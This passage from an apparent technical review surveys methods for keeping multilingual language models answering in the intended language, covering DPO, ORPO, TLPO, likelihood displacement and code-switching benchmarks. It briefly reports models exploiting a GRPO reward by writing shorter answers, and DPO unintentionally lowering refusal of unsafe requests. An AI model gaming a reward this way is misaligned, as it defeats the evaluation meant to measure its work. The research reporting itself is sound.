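Prompts in the same language as the chosen answer gave the best results in every language except Italian, the one language with few and noisy tests. Across all seven languages, including Italian, scores changed by an average of +0.4 points when the prompt's language matched the chosen answer's, −0.6 when it was random, and −0.9 when it matched the rejected answer's.

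The random version did almost as badly as the one that rewarded the wrong language. With seven languages, a random prompt is in the same language as the chosen answer only about one time in seven. In most of the other pairs, neither answer is in the language of the prompt, so the model learns to prefer one wrong language to another. A developer who mixes answers from a multilingual pool without checking the prompts could create many such pairs by accident.

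These scores come from tests of reading, knowledge and grammar, so the damage they show is to general performance and not to language choice.

### An earlier version in machine translation

The idea of training on wrong-language examples predates its use in chat models. Zan and colleagues made the wrongly tagged sentences described earlier by changing the instruction but not the answer. For a Chinese sentence with an English translation, they replaced the tag for English with one for German, which made the English text a wrong answer without anyone having to write or translate new text. They picked each wrong tag at random from all languages except the two in the sentence pair, so the model had to learn to follow the tag instead of avoiding one language.

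For an answer $\tilde{y}$ that doesn't match the wrong tag $\tilde{\ell}$, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_t \log\bigl(1 - P(\tilde{y}_t \mid x, \tilde{\ell}, \tilde{y}_{<t})\bigr)$$

This is called an unlikelihood loss. It penalises each token of the wrong-language answer in proportion to the probability the model gives it, so the penalty fades as those tokens become unlikely. DPO's penalty on the rejected answer fades much more slowly, as the Arabic and English example showed. The unlikelihood loss also has no chosen answer to compare with, so Zan and colleagues simultaneously trained on the original sentences with their correct tags to keep the model translating well.

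For the model trained on English and four other languages, the extra training took about 0.8 GPU hours, compared with 276 for the original training. It did little harm in the language pairs the model had already learned. The average BLEU score (out of 100) for translations to and from English fell only from 32.4 to 32.3. On the larger OPUS-100 set of languages, the share of translations in the wrong language fell from 93.7% to 14.6%.

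But training for too long made the translations worse. When the researchers continued training for 10,000 steps on OPUS-100, translation quality peaked at around 2,000 steps and declined after 3,000, even though the share of wrong-language translations stayed low. They suspect that the model had begun to overfit to the wrong-language examples.

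## Do mismatched-language pairs work, and what do they cost?

In the most direct test of mismatched-language pairs for chat models, *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, SmolLM2 1.7B and OLMo 2 7B, that often mixed other languages into their Korean. They used about 10,000 Korean prompts from the OIG dataset, each with a chosen answer in Korean and a rejected one in English. The Korean answer was a translation of the English one, so the two differed in little but language.

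They also built two other datasets. For the first, based on the KoAlpaca collection, they made rejected answers by inserting English or Chinese words at random points in good Korean answers. They kept the second, HC3, for testing, and describe its rejected answers as entirely English in one part of the paper and as mixed in another. The results below come from models trained on the OIG data.

Lee, Woo and colleagues compared SFT on the chosen answers alone, DPO on the pairs, and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which combines ideas from both.

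### How ORPO differs from SFT and DPO

SFT makes a good answer more likely but has no term that penalises a bad one. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, showed why this can matter. They trained a small model on only the chosen answers from a preference dataset, and the rejected answers became more likely too. ORPO therefore keeps the SFT loss and adds a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P(y_c\mid x) \;-\; \lambda\,\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_c\mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_r\mid x)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y\mid x)=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{1-P(y\mid x)}$$

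Here $P$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a long answer isn't at a disadvantage. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Unlike DPO, ORPO needs no frozen copy of the model, which halves the number of forward passes in training. Its SFT term also trains the model to make the chosen answer more likely, which DPO's loss doesn't require.

Lee, Woo and colleagues weight the penalty at 0.1, which makes it weak. Suppose the model gives the tokens of the Korean answer an average probability of 0.5 and those of the English answer 0.4. The penalty then pushes the English answer down only about a fifteenth as hard as the SFT term pushes the Korean answer up.

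### Results in Korean

The researchers sampled three answers to each of 1,000 prompts at three temperatures. The table gives the percentage of answers that were almost entirely in Korean, meaning over 90% of their sentences had at least 90% Korean words.

| Model and temperature | Before | DPO | SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 0.7 | 92.6 | 92.3 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| SmolLM2, 1.0 | 88.5 | 94.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
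| SmolLM2, 1.2 | 71.2 | 90.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| OLMo 2, 0.7 | 71.2 | 92.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| OLMo 2, 1.0 | 46.0 | 89.4 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| OLMo 2, 1.2 | 0.5 | 52.1 | 96.8 | 96.8 |

DPO on mismatched-language pairs clearly helped OLMo 2, but SFT, which doesn't use the rejected answers, helped more. ORPO did no better than SFT on OLMo 2 and at most 0.2 points better on SmolLM2. These figures suggest that nearly all of ORPO's benefit came from its SFT term, although the researchers conclude that penalising unwanted languages is effective.

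On the HC3 test set, ORPO's penalty widened the gap in loss between Korean and mixed answers more than the other methods did. This made little difference to the answers the models wrote, presumably because SFT had already made mixed answers very rare.

Most of the failures before training were also not language mismatches. At temperature 0.7, 96.3% of OLMo 2's answers had more than 90% Korean words, so at most 3.7% could have been wholly in English. DPO raised the 96.3% to 99.5%, and SFT and ORPO each raised it to 99.8%. On SmolLM2 at the same temperature, DPO lowered the share of answers with more than 90% Korean words from 96.1% to 94.2%.

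DPO's weaker results may be partly due to its settings. Lee, Woo and colleagues tried only one value of $\beta$ and didn't list learning rates in their tables of training settings. They say they didn't investigate why ORPO did better.

They found no significant loss of accuracy after SFT or ORPO on HAE-RAE, a multiple-choice test of Korean knowledge and vocabulary. But they didn't report DPO's score, and they left out harder reasoning tests because the models were small. Every training prompt and chosen answer was in Korean, and the evaluation measured only how much Korean the models wrote, so a model that had learned to answer even English questions in Korean would have scored just as well.

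### Preference training that made English the default

Much stronger evidence that preference pairs can change the language of whole answers comes from an experiment where they changed it in the wrong direction. In *LaCoMSA*, Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen (2026) tried to improve a model's answers in other languages by using its English answers as a guide, without human ratings or translation. Their main model was a version of Llama 3 8B already trained with SFT and DPO. It answered English prompts in English almost every time, but it answered Spanish, Russian, German and French prompts in the right language only 71% to 84% of the time.

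Their first method, multilingual self-alignment (MSA), relies on the finding that a model's middle layers represent texts with the same meaning similarly, whatever their language. For each prompt, the model wrote ten answers. MSA scored an answer $y$ to a non-English prompt by comparing its representation in layer 15 with those of the $N$ answers to the English version of the prompt:

$$r_{\text{MSA}}(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{sim}\bigl(y,\; y^{\text{en}}_i\bigr)$$

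Here $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity. The researchers made preference pairs from high- and low-scoring answers, then trained the model with DPO plus an SFT loss on the chosen answer. They repeated the whole procedure once with the trained model.

The score ignores the language of an answer. If the model answers a Russian question in English, that answer may closely resemble the English answers and get a high score. Tran and colleagues therefore also tested a second version, LaCoMSA, with a language-consistency term. It uses the last layer, where representations separate by language, and measures whether the answer is closer to the average representation of text in the target language ($c_{\text{target}}$) or in English ($c_{\text{en}}$):

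$$\phi(y) = \text{sim}(y, c_{\text{target}}) - \text{sim}(y, c_{\text{en}}), \qquad r_{\text{LaCoMSA}}(y) = \sigma\bigl(0.5\,[\phi(y) - r_{\text{MSA}}(y)]\bigr)\; r_{\text{MSA}}(y)$$

Suppose a Russian prompt has two answers, one in English with an MSA score of 0.9 and a $\phi$ of −0.3, and one in Russian with an MSA score of 0.8 and a $\phi$ of 0.3. The English answer ranks higher on MSA alone. With the language term, the scores become 0.32 for the English answer and 0.35 for the Russian one, so the Russian answer ranks first.

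The table gives the percentage of answers in the right language on X-AlpacaEval, a multilingual set of everyday instructions.

| | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 99.75 | 75.15 | 70.93 | 73.04 | 84.22 | 80.62 |
| MSA, round 1 | 99.75 | 34.41 | 30.31 | 37.52 | 50.43 | 50.48 |
| MSA, round 2 | 99.88 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 1.37 | 20.47 |
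| LaCoMSA, round 1 | 99.86 | 84.35 | 78.63 | 82.73 | 90.19 | 87.15 |
| LaCoMSA, round 2 | 99.63 | 89.57 | 83.98 | 87.20 | 93.54 | 90.78 |

After two rounds of MSA, the model almost never answered in Spanish, Russian, German or French, although the training used 3,000 prompts in each of the five languages. Balanced prompts therefore don't protect a model if the scoring rule favours English answers. The earlier calculation about stray pairs predicted this result, which shows that the mechanism can work in practice but not that it caused the Fanar fault. Tran and colleagues don't report how many of their pairs had an English answer chosen over one in another language, and the SFT term would have reinforced any English answer chosen this way.

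The two versions started from the same model and prompts and differed only in how they scored answers, so this is good causal evidence that the language term prevented the drift. After two rounds, LaCoMSA still answered 16% of Russian prompts in the wrong language. The term only adjusts the score, so an English answer can still win if it is much better otherwise. In the example above, a Russian answer with an MSA score of 0.7 would narrowly lose. A language detector that removed every wrong-language answer from the chosen side would be stricter, but Tran and colleagues didn't test one.

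LaCoMSA changed scores on general benchmarks only slightly. Accuracy fell from 46.5% to 45.6% on a multilingual science test and rose from 53.5% to 55.1% on a knowledge test. But MSA's scores were almost the same, even though the model had nearly stopped writing in four of its five languages, so these tests evidently can't detect this failure.

An AI judge's scores also failed to reflect the language errors on MT-Bench, a conversation test. After the first round, GPT-4o rated MSA's answers to Russian prompts 8.18 out of ten and LaCoMSA's 7.96, although only 30% of MSA's answers were in Russian, compared with 71% of LaCoMSA's. On X-AlpacaEval, where the judge compared each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, MSA's average win rate fell from 12.3% to 6.4% over two rounds, while LaCoMSA's rose to 19.1%.

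### TLPO, which trains on single tokens

DPO and ORPO compare whole answers, although the error may be a single word. Choo and colleagues developed token-level policy optimization (TLPO) to correct only the place where the language changes. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a prompt, and a detector finds the confusion point, the first token in an unintended language. If there isn't one, training skips the answer.
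2. The algorithm lists the 16 tokens that the model considers most likely at that point.
3. The model continues from each candidate for three more tokens, because a single character may take several tokens. The detector checks the result, and each candidate gets a reward that depends on whether it led to a foreign character.
4. The algorithm turns the rewards into training weights, called advantages, which are positive for acceptable tokens and negative for the others.
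5. Training makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. It limits the size of each update and penalises movement away from the original model.

If $p_i$ is the probability of candidate $i$ and $R_i$ its reward, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{p_i\,(R_i-\mu)}{Z}$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward weighted by probability, and $Z$ scales the advantages so that their absolute values add up to one. Because there are only two possible rewards, the acceptable tokens always share a total advantage of 0.5 and the wrong ones share −0.5, in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose an Arabic answer has four candidates: two Arabic tokens with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and two foreign ones with 0.4 and 0.1. The Arabic tokens get 0.375 and 0.125, and the foreign ones −0.4 and −0.1.

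This weighting should keep the model's preferences among acceptable tokens roughly as they were. In trials with Llama 3.1 8B in Korean, simpler formulas stopped the language errors equally well but lowered accuracy more. Accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points with only four candidates, but by less than one point with 16 or more. Training on the 16 candidates also made wrong-language tokens outside the list less likely.

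Choo and colleagues compared TLPO with SFT, DPO and ORPO on four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, Ministral 8B and Gemma 3 4B) in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. They trained each model separately for each language, which made 16 runs per method. The table gives, as percentages, the average response pass rate (the share of answers with no foreign words) and the average accuracy on ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and maths.

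| | Pass rate, English tolerated | Accuracy | Pass rate, English counted as foreign | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 96.68 | 58.35 | 63.27 | 58.24 |
| SFT | 99.14 | 50.71 | 47.20 | 50.71 |
| DPO | 98.31 | 55.94 | 72.73 | 54.60 |
| ORPO | 97.27 | 55.12 | 69.75 | 54.61 |
| TLPO | 99.19 | 58.08 | 77.59 | 56.17 |

When English was tolerated, TLPO had the highest pass rate and lost almost no accuracy. SFT came within 0.05 points of that pass rate but lost 7.6 points of accuracy. Under the stricter rule, every method lost accuracy and SFT made the language errors worse.

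Choo and colleagues also tried GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They gave an answer +1 if it contained no foreign text, with English allowed, and −1 if it did. Llama and Ministral soon wrote much shorter answers, and Gemma's shrank to about three quarters of their original length, while the length of Qwen's stayed stable. The researchers think the models were exploiting the reward, since a shorter answer has fewer places where foreign text could appear. They left GRPO out of the main comparison.

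### What the DPO pairs contained

These results are weaker evidence about whole answers in the wrong language than the table may suggest. To build pairs for DPO and ORPO, Choo and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt from the model, then chose one without language confusion and rejected one with it. When they tolerated English, an English answer to an Arabic question counted as free of confusion, so it could be the chosen one. The rejected answers contained text in a third language, often perhaps only a word or two.

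Most of the rejected answers under the stricter rule probably weren't wholly English, though the rule allowed them to be. On the Language Confusion Benchmark's monolingual prompts, which resemble the training prompts, 99.65% of the words were in the target language before training. About one answer in six contained some English, but very few can have been entirely in English. Most of the pairs were therefore probably same-language pairs with stray English words in the rejected answer.

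The models do seem to have often answered in English on one of the strict tests, a translated knowledge test called MMMLU. Before training, only 58.3% of their words were in the target language. ORPO raised this to 71.4% and DPO to 65.4%, but TLPO raised it only to 60.3%. TLPO's advantage on stray words may therefore not extend to answers that are mostly in English.

How the training answers were selected may also explain why SFT did so well in the Korean experiment but made things worse here. Lee, Woo and colleagues kept only chosen answers written entirely in Korean. Choo and colleagues removed prompts that contained foreign characters, but they don't mention filtering the answers used for SFT. If those answers contained English terms, SFT would have taught the models to use them. The accuracy figures for SFT are identical under both rules, which suggests the researchers trained one set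 of SFT models and scored it twice.

### One failed run behind most of DPO's cost

DPO's average loss of 2.4 points comes mostly from a single run, Qwen3-8B in Japanese, where accuracy fell from 67.8% to 34.4%. If we leave that run out of the results with English tolerated, the average losses change as follows:

| | All 16 runs | Without Qwen3-8B in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.6 points | 6.8 points |
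| DPO | 2.4 points | 0.4 points |
| ORPO | 3.2 points | 1.4 points |
| TLPO | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |

DPO reduced accuracy about as little as TLPO did in 15 of the 16 runs, but it failed badly in the remaining run, on Qwen3-8B in Japanese. Its average drop therefore overstates the usual drop. One collapse in 16 runs is still a serious risk, and ORPO and SFT also did badly in that setting, while TLPO didn't.

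The failed model also shows why checking the language of the answers isn't enough. Its response pass rate, which measures whether answers are in the right language, rose from 98.3% to 99.2%, while its score for following Japanese instructions fell from 62.1% to 2.2%.

SFT lowered benchmark scores more than DPO did, and more consistently. The same pattern appeared in a different experiment, in which Zhang, Basirat and Elliott trained EuroLLM-9B on another model's answers in seven European languages. Two forms of SFT lowered its benchmark scores by 3.4 to 10.3 points in every language, while DPO on pairs of such answers changed them by between -0.7 and +1.7 points. Since SFT was the more effective method in the Korean experiment, this suggests a trade-off between effectiveness and preserving benchmark scores.

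### When the rejected answer is right except for its language

Choo and colleagues object that comparing whole answers can suppress valid information in the rejected one. An English answer to an Arabic question may be accurate and well written, yet DPO makes the whole answer less likely.

The objection is strongest when the two answers differ in content. A model might solve 60% of maths problems when it drifts into English, but only 40% when it stays in Swahili. If developers then pair a random Swahili answer with a random English one and always reject the English, they reject a correct answer in favour of a wrong one in 36% of pairs, and do the opposite in only 16%. On balance, the training favours wrong answers. Such gaps do occur, as with the reasoning model described earlier, which solved far more of the harder problems after it had switched away from Swahili.

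The usual approach is to give both answers in a pair the same content, as Shmidman and colleagues did for DictaLM 2.0. A correct English answer is then rejected only in favor of a correct Hebrew one. If the data also include English prompts with pairs in which the English answer is preferred, training raises the probability of the English answer after English prompts.

A result from Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, helps to show why this should work. For a simplified case with one prompt and one-token answers, they proved that DPO changes the log-probability of any other token $z$ in proportion to

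$$W_z \cdot (W_c - W_r)$$

plus a term that is the same for every token. $W_z$, $W_c$ and $W_r$ are the stored vectors with which the model scores that token, the chosen one and the rejected one. Whatever the chosen and rejected tokens have in common therefore cancels.

In a simplified example, each vector has only two components, one for meaning and one for language. The prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" in Arabic, and the table gives this product for four possible answers. For simplicity, the table uses the same formula for the chosen and rejected tokens too.

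| Answer | Vector (meaning, language) | Chosen: Arabic "Canberra"; rejected: English "Canberra" | Chosen: Arabic "Sydney"; rejected: English "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic "Canberra" | (1, 1) | +2 | 0 |
| Arabic "Sydney" | (−1, 1) | +2 | +4 |
| English "Canberra" | (1, −1) | −2 | −4 |
| English "Sydney" | (−1, −1) | −2 | 0 |

With the same-content pair, both Arabic answers gain equally, so training changes the language without affecting the choice of city. With the other pair, the wrong Arabic answer gains most. Real vectors don't separate meaning and language this neatly, so training could damage some content even when the translations are perfect.

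No experiment described here compares same-content pairs with differing-content pairs while keeping everything else equal. The Korean pairs were translations, and the ORPO model lost no measurable knowledge, but SFT produced most of the improvement there. The pairs that Choo and colleagues sampled could differ in content, and DPO still did little harm in 15 of 16 runs. The objection is sound in principle, but there is little evidence yet on how much harm differing content causes in practice.

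### When both answers lose probability

Razin and colleagues also studied the drop in both answers' probabilities described earlier. They call this likelihood displacement, and consider it benign if the lost probability goes to answers about as good as the chosen one and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

They found both kinds even when they trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, but much of it went to variants such as "yes", which did no harm. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so subtracting one word's vector from the other's removes much of what makes "No" a negative answer, and what remains can point towards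 an unrelated or opposite word.

The same thing happened with full answers. Razin and colleagues trained chat models to refuse unsafe requests, on pairs of answers sampled from the models themselves. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. DPO instead lowered the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%.

To predict which pairs cause displacement, they derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $h_k$ is the model's final internal state just before it writes token $k$ of an answer, the score is

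$$\text{CHES} = \Bigl(\sum_{k \in y_c} h_k\Bigr)\cdot\Bigl(\sum_{k \in y_r} h_k\Bigr) - \Bigl\lVert \sum_{k \in y_c} h_k \Bigr\rVert^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly, and the chosen one is likely to lose more probability. On UltraFeedback, subsets with higher scores led to larger drops in every model tested. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier researchers had proposed as a warning sign, didn't predict the drops.

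This is fairly good news for mismatched-language pairs. In the refusal experiment, pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have lower scores than pairs with two answers of the same kind, once the researchers adjusted for length. Similarly, an Arabic answer and an English answer differ in the quality that the training is meant to change. The score uses the model's final internal states, where Tran and colleagues found that languages separate, so even exact translations may look quite different. But none of these papers calculates the score for mismatched-language pairs.

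Displacement could still do harm in such a pair. In the example with two-component vectors, a common Arabic word with the vector (0, 2) would get +4 from the same-content pair, twice as much as Arabic "Canberra". If that word was already fairly likely, it could take probability from the correct answer. The model would then write more Arabic but give worse answers.

The lengths of the two answers also affect the score. Razin and colleagues found that the products between internal states are nearly always positive, so a long rejected answer raises the score. Suppose every product equals one, and an answer takes 300 tokens in Arabic and 200 in English. The score is −30,000 if the Arabic version is chosen and +20,000 if the English version is. Many tokenizers split Arabic into more tokens than English, so in a two-way dataset the pairs with English prompts, which reject the Arabic version, may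 be riskier.

Pairs made by inserting a few foreign words into a good answer look riskier because the two answers are nearly identical. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish model, warns that DPO can lower the chosen answer's probability when the two answers differ only slightly. The model's developers used DPO-Positive, a variant that also penalises this drop, and selected pairs whose answers differed enough. Adding an SFT loss on the chosen answer can also help. In the refusal experiment, it prevented the drop in refusals, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate further.

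## Which language is right when the conversation contains several?

The rule "answer in the language of the prompt" is clear only if the prompt is in one language. OpenAI describes the behavior loosely on a help page for developers, saying that a Spanish prompt is "likely" to get a Spanish response and that, if the input mixes languages, the model "can often keep up with the context".

Two obvious ways to make the rule more exact are to have the model answer in the language of the request itself or in the language of most of the text it receives. The table shows what each version would do for a user who speaks Korean and English.

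| What the model receives | Expected answer | Language of the request | Language of most of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| An English question with a few Korean nouns | English | English | English |
| A Korean instruction to edit an English draft | English | Korean | English |
| A Korean question about an English passage | Korean | Korean | English |
| A Korean question, then a long English search result | Korean | Korean | English |

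A model that always replies in the language of the request would return the edited English draft in Korean, while one that replies in the language of most of the text would answer both Korean questions in English. The edit and the question about a passage mix the two languages in exactly the same way but need replies in different languages, so no rule based only on which languages appear where can get both right. The model has to work out what the user wants done with the text.

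Users also change language from one message to the next. In *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026), 42 students in Aruba and Curaçao chatted with a model. Many people there use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local creole, Papiamento or Papiamentu. The students switched languages between messages but rarely within one. They used English most, but Spanish or the creole made up 15% of messages about university life and 24% of messages about local food and culture. For these users, the language of the latest message would usually be the right one. But few users would want the model to change language because they pasted an error message written in another language.

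### How researchers established what users expect

Oh and colleagues built the OLA (output language alignment) benchmark to test whether models can infer the expected language. They first looked at 335 real chatbot conversations that mixed Korean and English. Users specified the response language in only 45 of them, many of which were translation requests.

In the benchmark's simple setting, sentences mix two languages, and the model should answer in the matrix language, the one that supplies the grammar. "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트 before the main 운동?" has English as its matrix language, although the words for "warm-up set" and "exercise" are Korean. GPT-4o created the mixed sentences by swapping nouns from the other language into 299 ordinary questions, producing versions with English grammar and versions with Korean grammar.

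In the complex setting, the instruction is in one language and the text it refers to is in the other. The model is expected to answer in the language of the instruction if the task is to explain, summarise or answer questions about the text, and in the language of the text if the task is to edit or continue it.

The six native speakers then chose the answer language they would expect for each prompt, and the researchers kept only prompts on which at least two agreed. That left 279 mixed questions with Korean grammar and 258 with English grammar. Of 60 instruction templates, 57 remained in Korean and 54 in English. The researchers placed each template before and after several texts, which made 1,110 prompts. The speakers took mismatches as seriously for the templates as they had for the mixed questions. For over 90% of the templates, at least two rated a wrong-language answer "uncomfortable"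 or "critical".

The benchmark therefore contains fairly clear cases, and people don't always agree on less clear ones. In a pilot, the language of a single word such as "essay" influenced which language speakers expected the essay to be in, so the researchers turned such requests into questions. The speakers could also choose only Korean, English or "either", although some users might like a mixed answer. Bush and colleagues cite earlier studies in which multilingual users preferred chatbots that mix languages, but reacted badly to mixing that was unpredictable or ungrammatical.

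### Models favoured the language that wasn't English

The five models passed 60.9% to 85.8% of the prompts in the simple setting and 57.9% to 68.0% in the complex one. An answer passed if most of its sentences were in the expected language. When the prompt named the language, the models nearly always passed.

The complex scores are worse than they look because the templates are split about evenly between the two types of task, so a model that always answered in Korean would pass about half of the prompts.

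In the simple setting, nearly all the errors went in one direction. Oh and colleagues also made questions that mix English with either Chinese or Indonesian. The table gives pass rates in percent. The first figure in each cell is for questions with English grammar, which call for an English answer, and the second is for questions with the other language's grammar.

| Model | Korean–English | Chinese–English | Indonesian–English |
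|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.2 / 100 | 36.5 / 99.3 | 41.6 / 99.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.5 / 100 | 8.8 / 99.3 | 16.9 / 97.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 71.7 / 97.3 | 79.4 / 98.5 | 44.4 / 97.9 |
| EXAONE 4 32B | 49.0 / 100 | 67.7 / 74.3 | 68.0 / 88.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 54.3 / 99.0 | 32.5 / 97.4 | 31.5 / 93.8 |

The Korean–English figures seem to include prompts that the speakers disagreed on. The models scored 1.6 to 3.5 points higher on the 258 verified questions with English grammar. Native speakers didn't check the expected language of the Chinese and Indonesian questions. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

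How often users would see this error depends on how they mix languages. Korean speakers often use English words in Korean sentences, but English questions full of Korean nouns are probably much rarer. On the benchmark, which has equal numbers of both kinds, GPT-5.1 answers about 62% of mixed questions in the right language. If 95% of them had Korean grammar, it would answer about 96% in the right language.

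### What influences the model's choice

Oh and colleagues looked for cues that predicted the answer's language in the questions with English grammar, because models answered the other questions in Korean over 99% of the time. The larger the share of Latin letters in a question, the more often models answered in English. Models also tended to answer in the language of the last word, while the first word had no comparable effect. The warm-up question ends with the Korean word for exercise, which would favour a Korean answer.

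These are correlations. A question that ends in Korean may also contain more Korean, and the researchers didn't separate the two effects by moving the same Korean word around within a sentence. Differences in script can't fully explain the bias, because it also appeared with Indonesian, which uses the Latin alphabet.

Post-training strengthened the bias. Qwen 2.5 and OLMo models that had been through SFT and preference training answered in Korean more often than their base versions, which helped when Korean was expected and hurt when English was. Versions trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers moved partway back towards English. The comparison doesn't separate SFT from preference training, so either could have caused the shift towards Korean.

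On questions with Korean grammar, stray characters from unrelated scripts such as Cyrillic became more common with each stage of OLMo's training. They appeared in 0.24% of the base model's answers, 1.88% after SFT, 7.77% after DPO and 10.25% after reinforcement learning. Preference training also led to more stray foreign words in the Command R experiment.

#### Explaining the rule to the model

If models don't infer the rule, developers could state it. Oh and colleagues wrote a system prompt that explained the matrix language and the difference between questions about a text and edits to it. In a second version, they added four worked examples. The results on the 258 verified questions with English grammar, in percent, varied enormously:

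| Model | No rule | Rule | Rule and four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.7 | 96.5 | 98.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.4 | 41.5 | 16.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 57.4 | 34.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 75.2 | 26.0 | 2.7 |
| EXAONE 4 | 52.3 | 45.7 | 48.4 |

The rule almost solved the problem for Gemini, but Qwen went from the best model without it to the worst with it. On Korean instructions with English text, the effects ranged from a gain of 9.8 points for EXAONE with the examples to a loss of 22.8 points for OLMo without them.

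Asking models to reason first didn't reliably help either. When the researchers told them to state which language they should use and why before answering, most models did substantially worse on the mixed questions. On average, over 92% of answers were in the language the model had just chosen, so most errors came from choosing the wrong language, not from failing to write in the chosen one. The one clear exception was a model that followed its stated choice only 58.7% of the time on questions with Korean grammar.

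### Is the majority language still the default?

Most models are trained on far more English than Korean, yet on these questions they drifted towards Korean. This contradicts any general claim that models fall back on the most common language in their training data.

Foreign-language search results have the opposite effect. *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions that came with passages to answer from. The question, instructions and four worked examples were all in one language, and only the language of the passages varied. In one test with Chinese questions, 92.0% of answers were in Chinese when the passages were in Chinese, but only 68.4% were when the passages were in English. Wrong-language answers were usually in English, even when the question was in Arabic and the passages were in Russian. Some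 of these errors may be minor, since the researchers found that about 55% to 74% of the failures involved a different spelling or transliteration of a name, and an answer to such a question may be little more than a name.

In *XRAG*, Liu, Trenous and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in larger models from 2024. They asked the models questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic about English news articles. The models answered some of them in English, although the prompt told them to use the language of the question. Mistral Large made this error most often, and GPT-4o and Command R+ least. The error was rare when half the articles were in the user's language, which suggests that the mix of languages in the supplied text matters.

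A model may answer in English when it has to read a lot of English, or when the prompt contains two conflicting languages and neither is English. A few Korean nouns in an English question can instead lead it to answer in Korean. The studies used different models and tasks, so comparing these effects directly would require testing the same models on both kinds of prompt.

Oh and colleagues suggest that mixed-language training examples may mostly have non-English answers. If so, the default could still be the majority language, but the majority among similar prompts rather than across the whole dataset. Suppose 95,000 of 100,000 training examples are entirely in English and 1,000 mix Korean and English. If 950 of the mixed prompts have Korean answers, a model can learn to answer mixed prompts in Korean, even though Korean is rare in the data overall.

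These experiments don't directly test the Fanar team's explanation. Abbas and colleagues were concerned with unequal numbers of Arabic and English preference pairs, and none of the experiments varied that ratio. But the results do mean that a developer who balances the number of pairs in each language should also check which language the chosen answers use for each kind of prompt.

### CS-DPO: preference pairs for mixed questions

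Oh and colleagues then tried to correct OLMo 3.1 with a method they call code-switching aware DPO (CS-DPO). The model had already been through SFT and DPO, and they gave it another round of DPO on 1,079 pairs. To build the pairs, they turned prompts from LIMA, a small public fine-tuning dataset, into mixed-language questions with English or Korean grammar and sampled answers from the model. The chosen answer was in the matrix language and the rejected one wasn't. If none of the sampled answers was in the matrix language, they added an explicit language instruction to get one, then left it out of the training prompt.

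The pairs contained only mixed questions in Korean and English, so four of the six tests below used kinds of prompt that the model hadn't trained on. Pass rates are in percent.

| Prompt | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English grammar, Korean nouns | 57.36 | 66.28 | +8.92 |
| Korean grammar, English nouns | 99.29 | 99.65 | +0.36 |
| English instruction, Korean text | 47.90 | 43.77 | −4.13 |
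| Korean instruction, English text | 77.84 | 83.96 | +6.12 |
| English grammar, Chinese nouns | 32.47 | 49.07 | +16.60 |
| Chinese grammar, English nouns | 97.42 | 95.94 | −1.48 |

These figures come from the paper's results table, and some differ from those in its text. The text gives a rise from 54.27% to 62.11% for the first row and a final score of 47.97% for English questions with Chinese nouns. The text's first-row figures probably include some prompts that the speakers' checks had excluded, because 54.27% is also OLMo's score on the larger set. The paper's table also prints the last change as −1.88, although the two scores differ by 1.48.

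The model improved on questions with Chinese nouns even though this training included no Chinese examples, so it learned something that wasn't specific to Korean. But it may not have learned the matrix-language rule. A general shift towards English would also raise both scores for questions with English grammar, and might barely show on questions with Korean grammar, where the model was already almost perfect. Such a shift would also fit the slight fall in the score for questions with Chinese grammar. To distinguish it from the rule, researchers would need prompts with English grammar and prompts with other grammar on which the model is unsure which language to use.

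The model did worse on English instructions with Korean text, now passing 43.77% of them, slightly less than it would by always answering in one language. A stronger tendency to answer in English should help with English questions about Korean text but harm edits to that text, which should stay in Korean. The paper doesn't give separate scores for the two tasks, so this is a guess. The drop is also only about 22 prompts out of 540, after a single training run.

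After training, a third of the English questions with Korean nouns still got answers in the wrong language. The researchers did not compare this training with SFT on the chosen answers alone, which worked better than DPO in the Korean experiment by Lee, Woo and colleagues. They also reported no tests of general ability, so the effect of the extra training on it is unknown.

### When a search result changes the language

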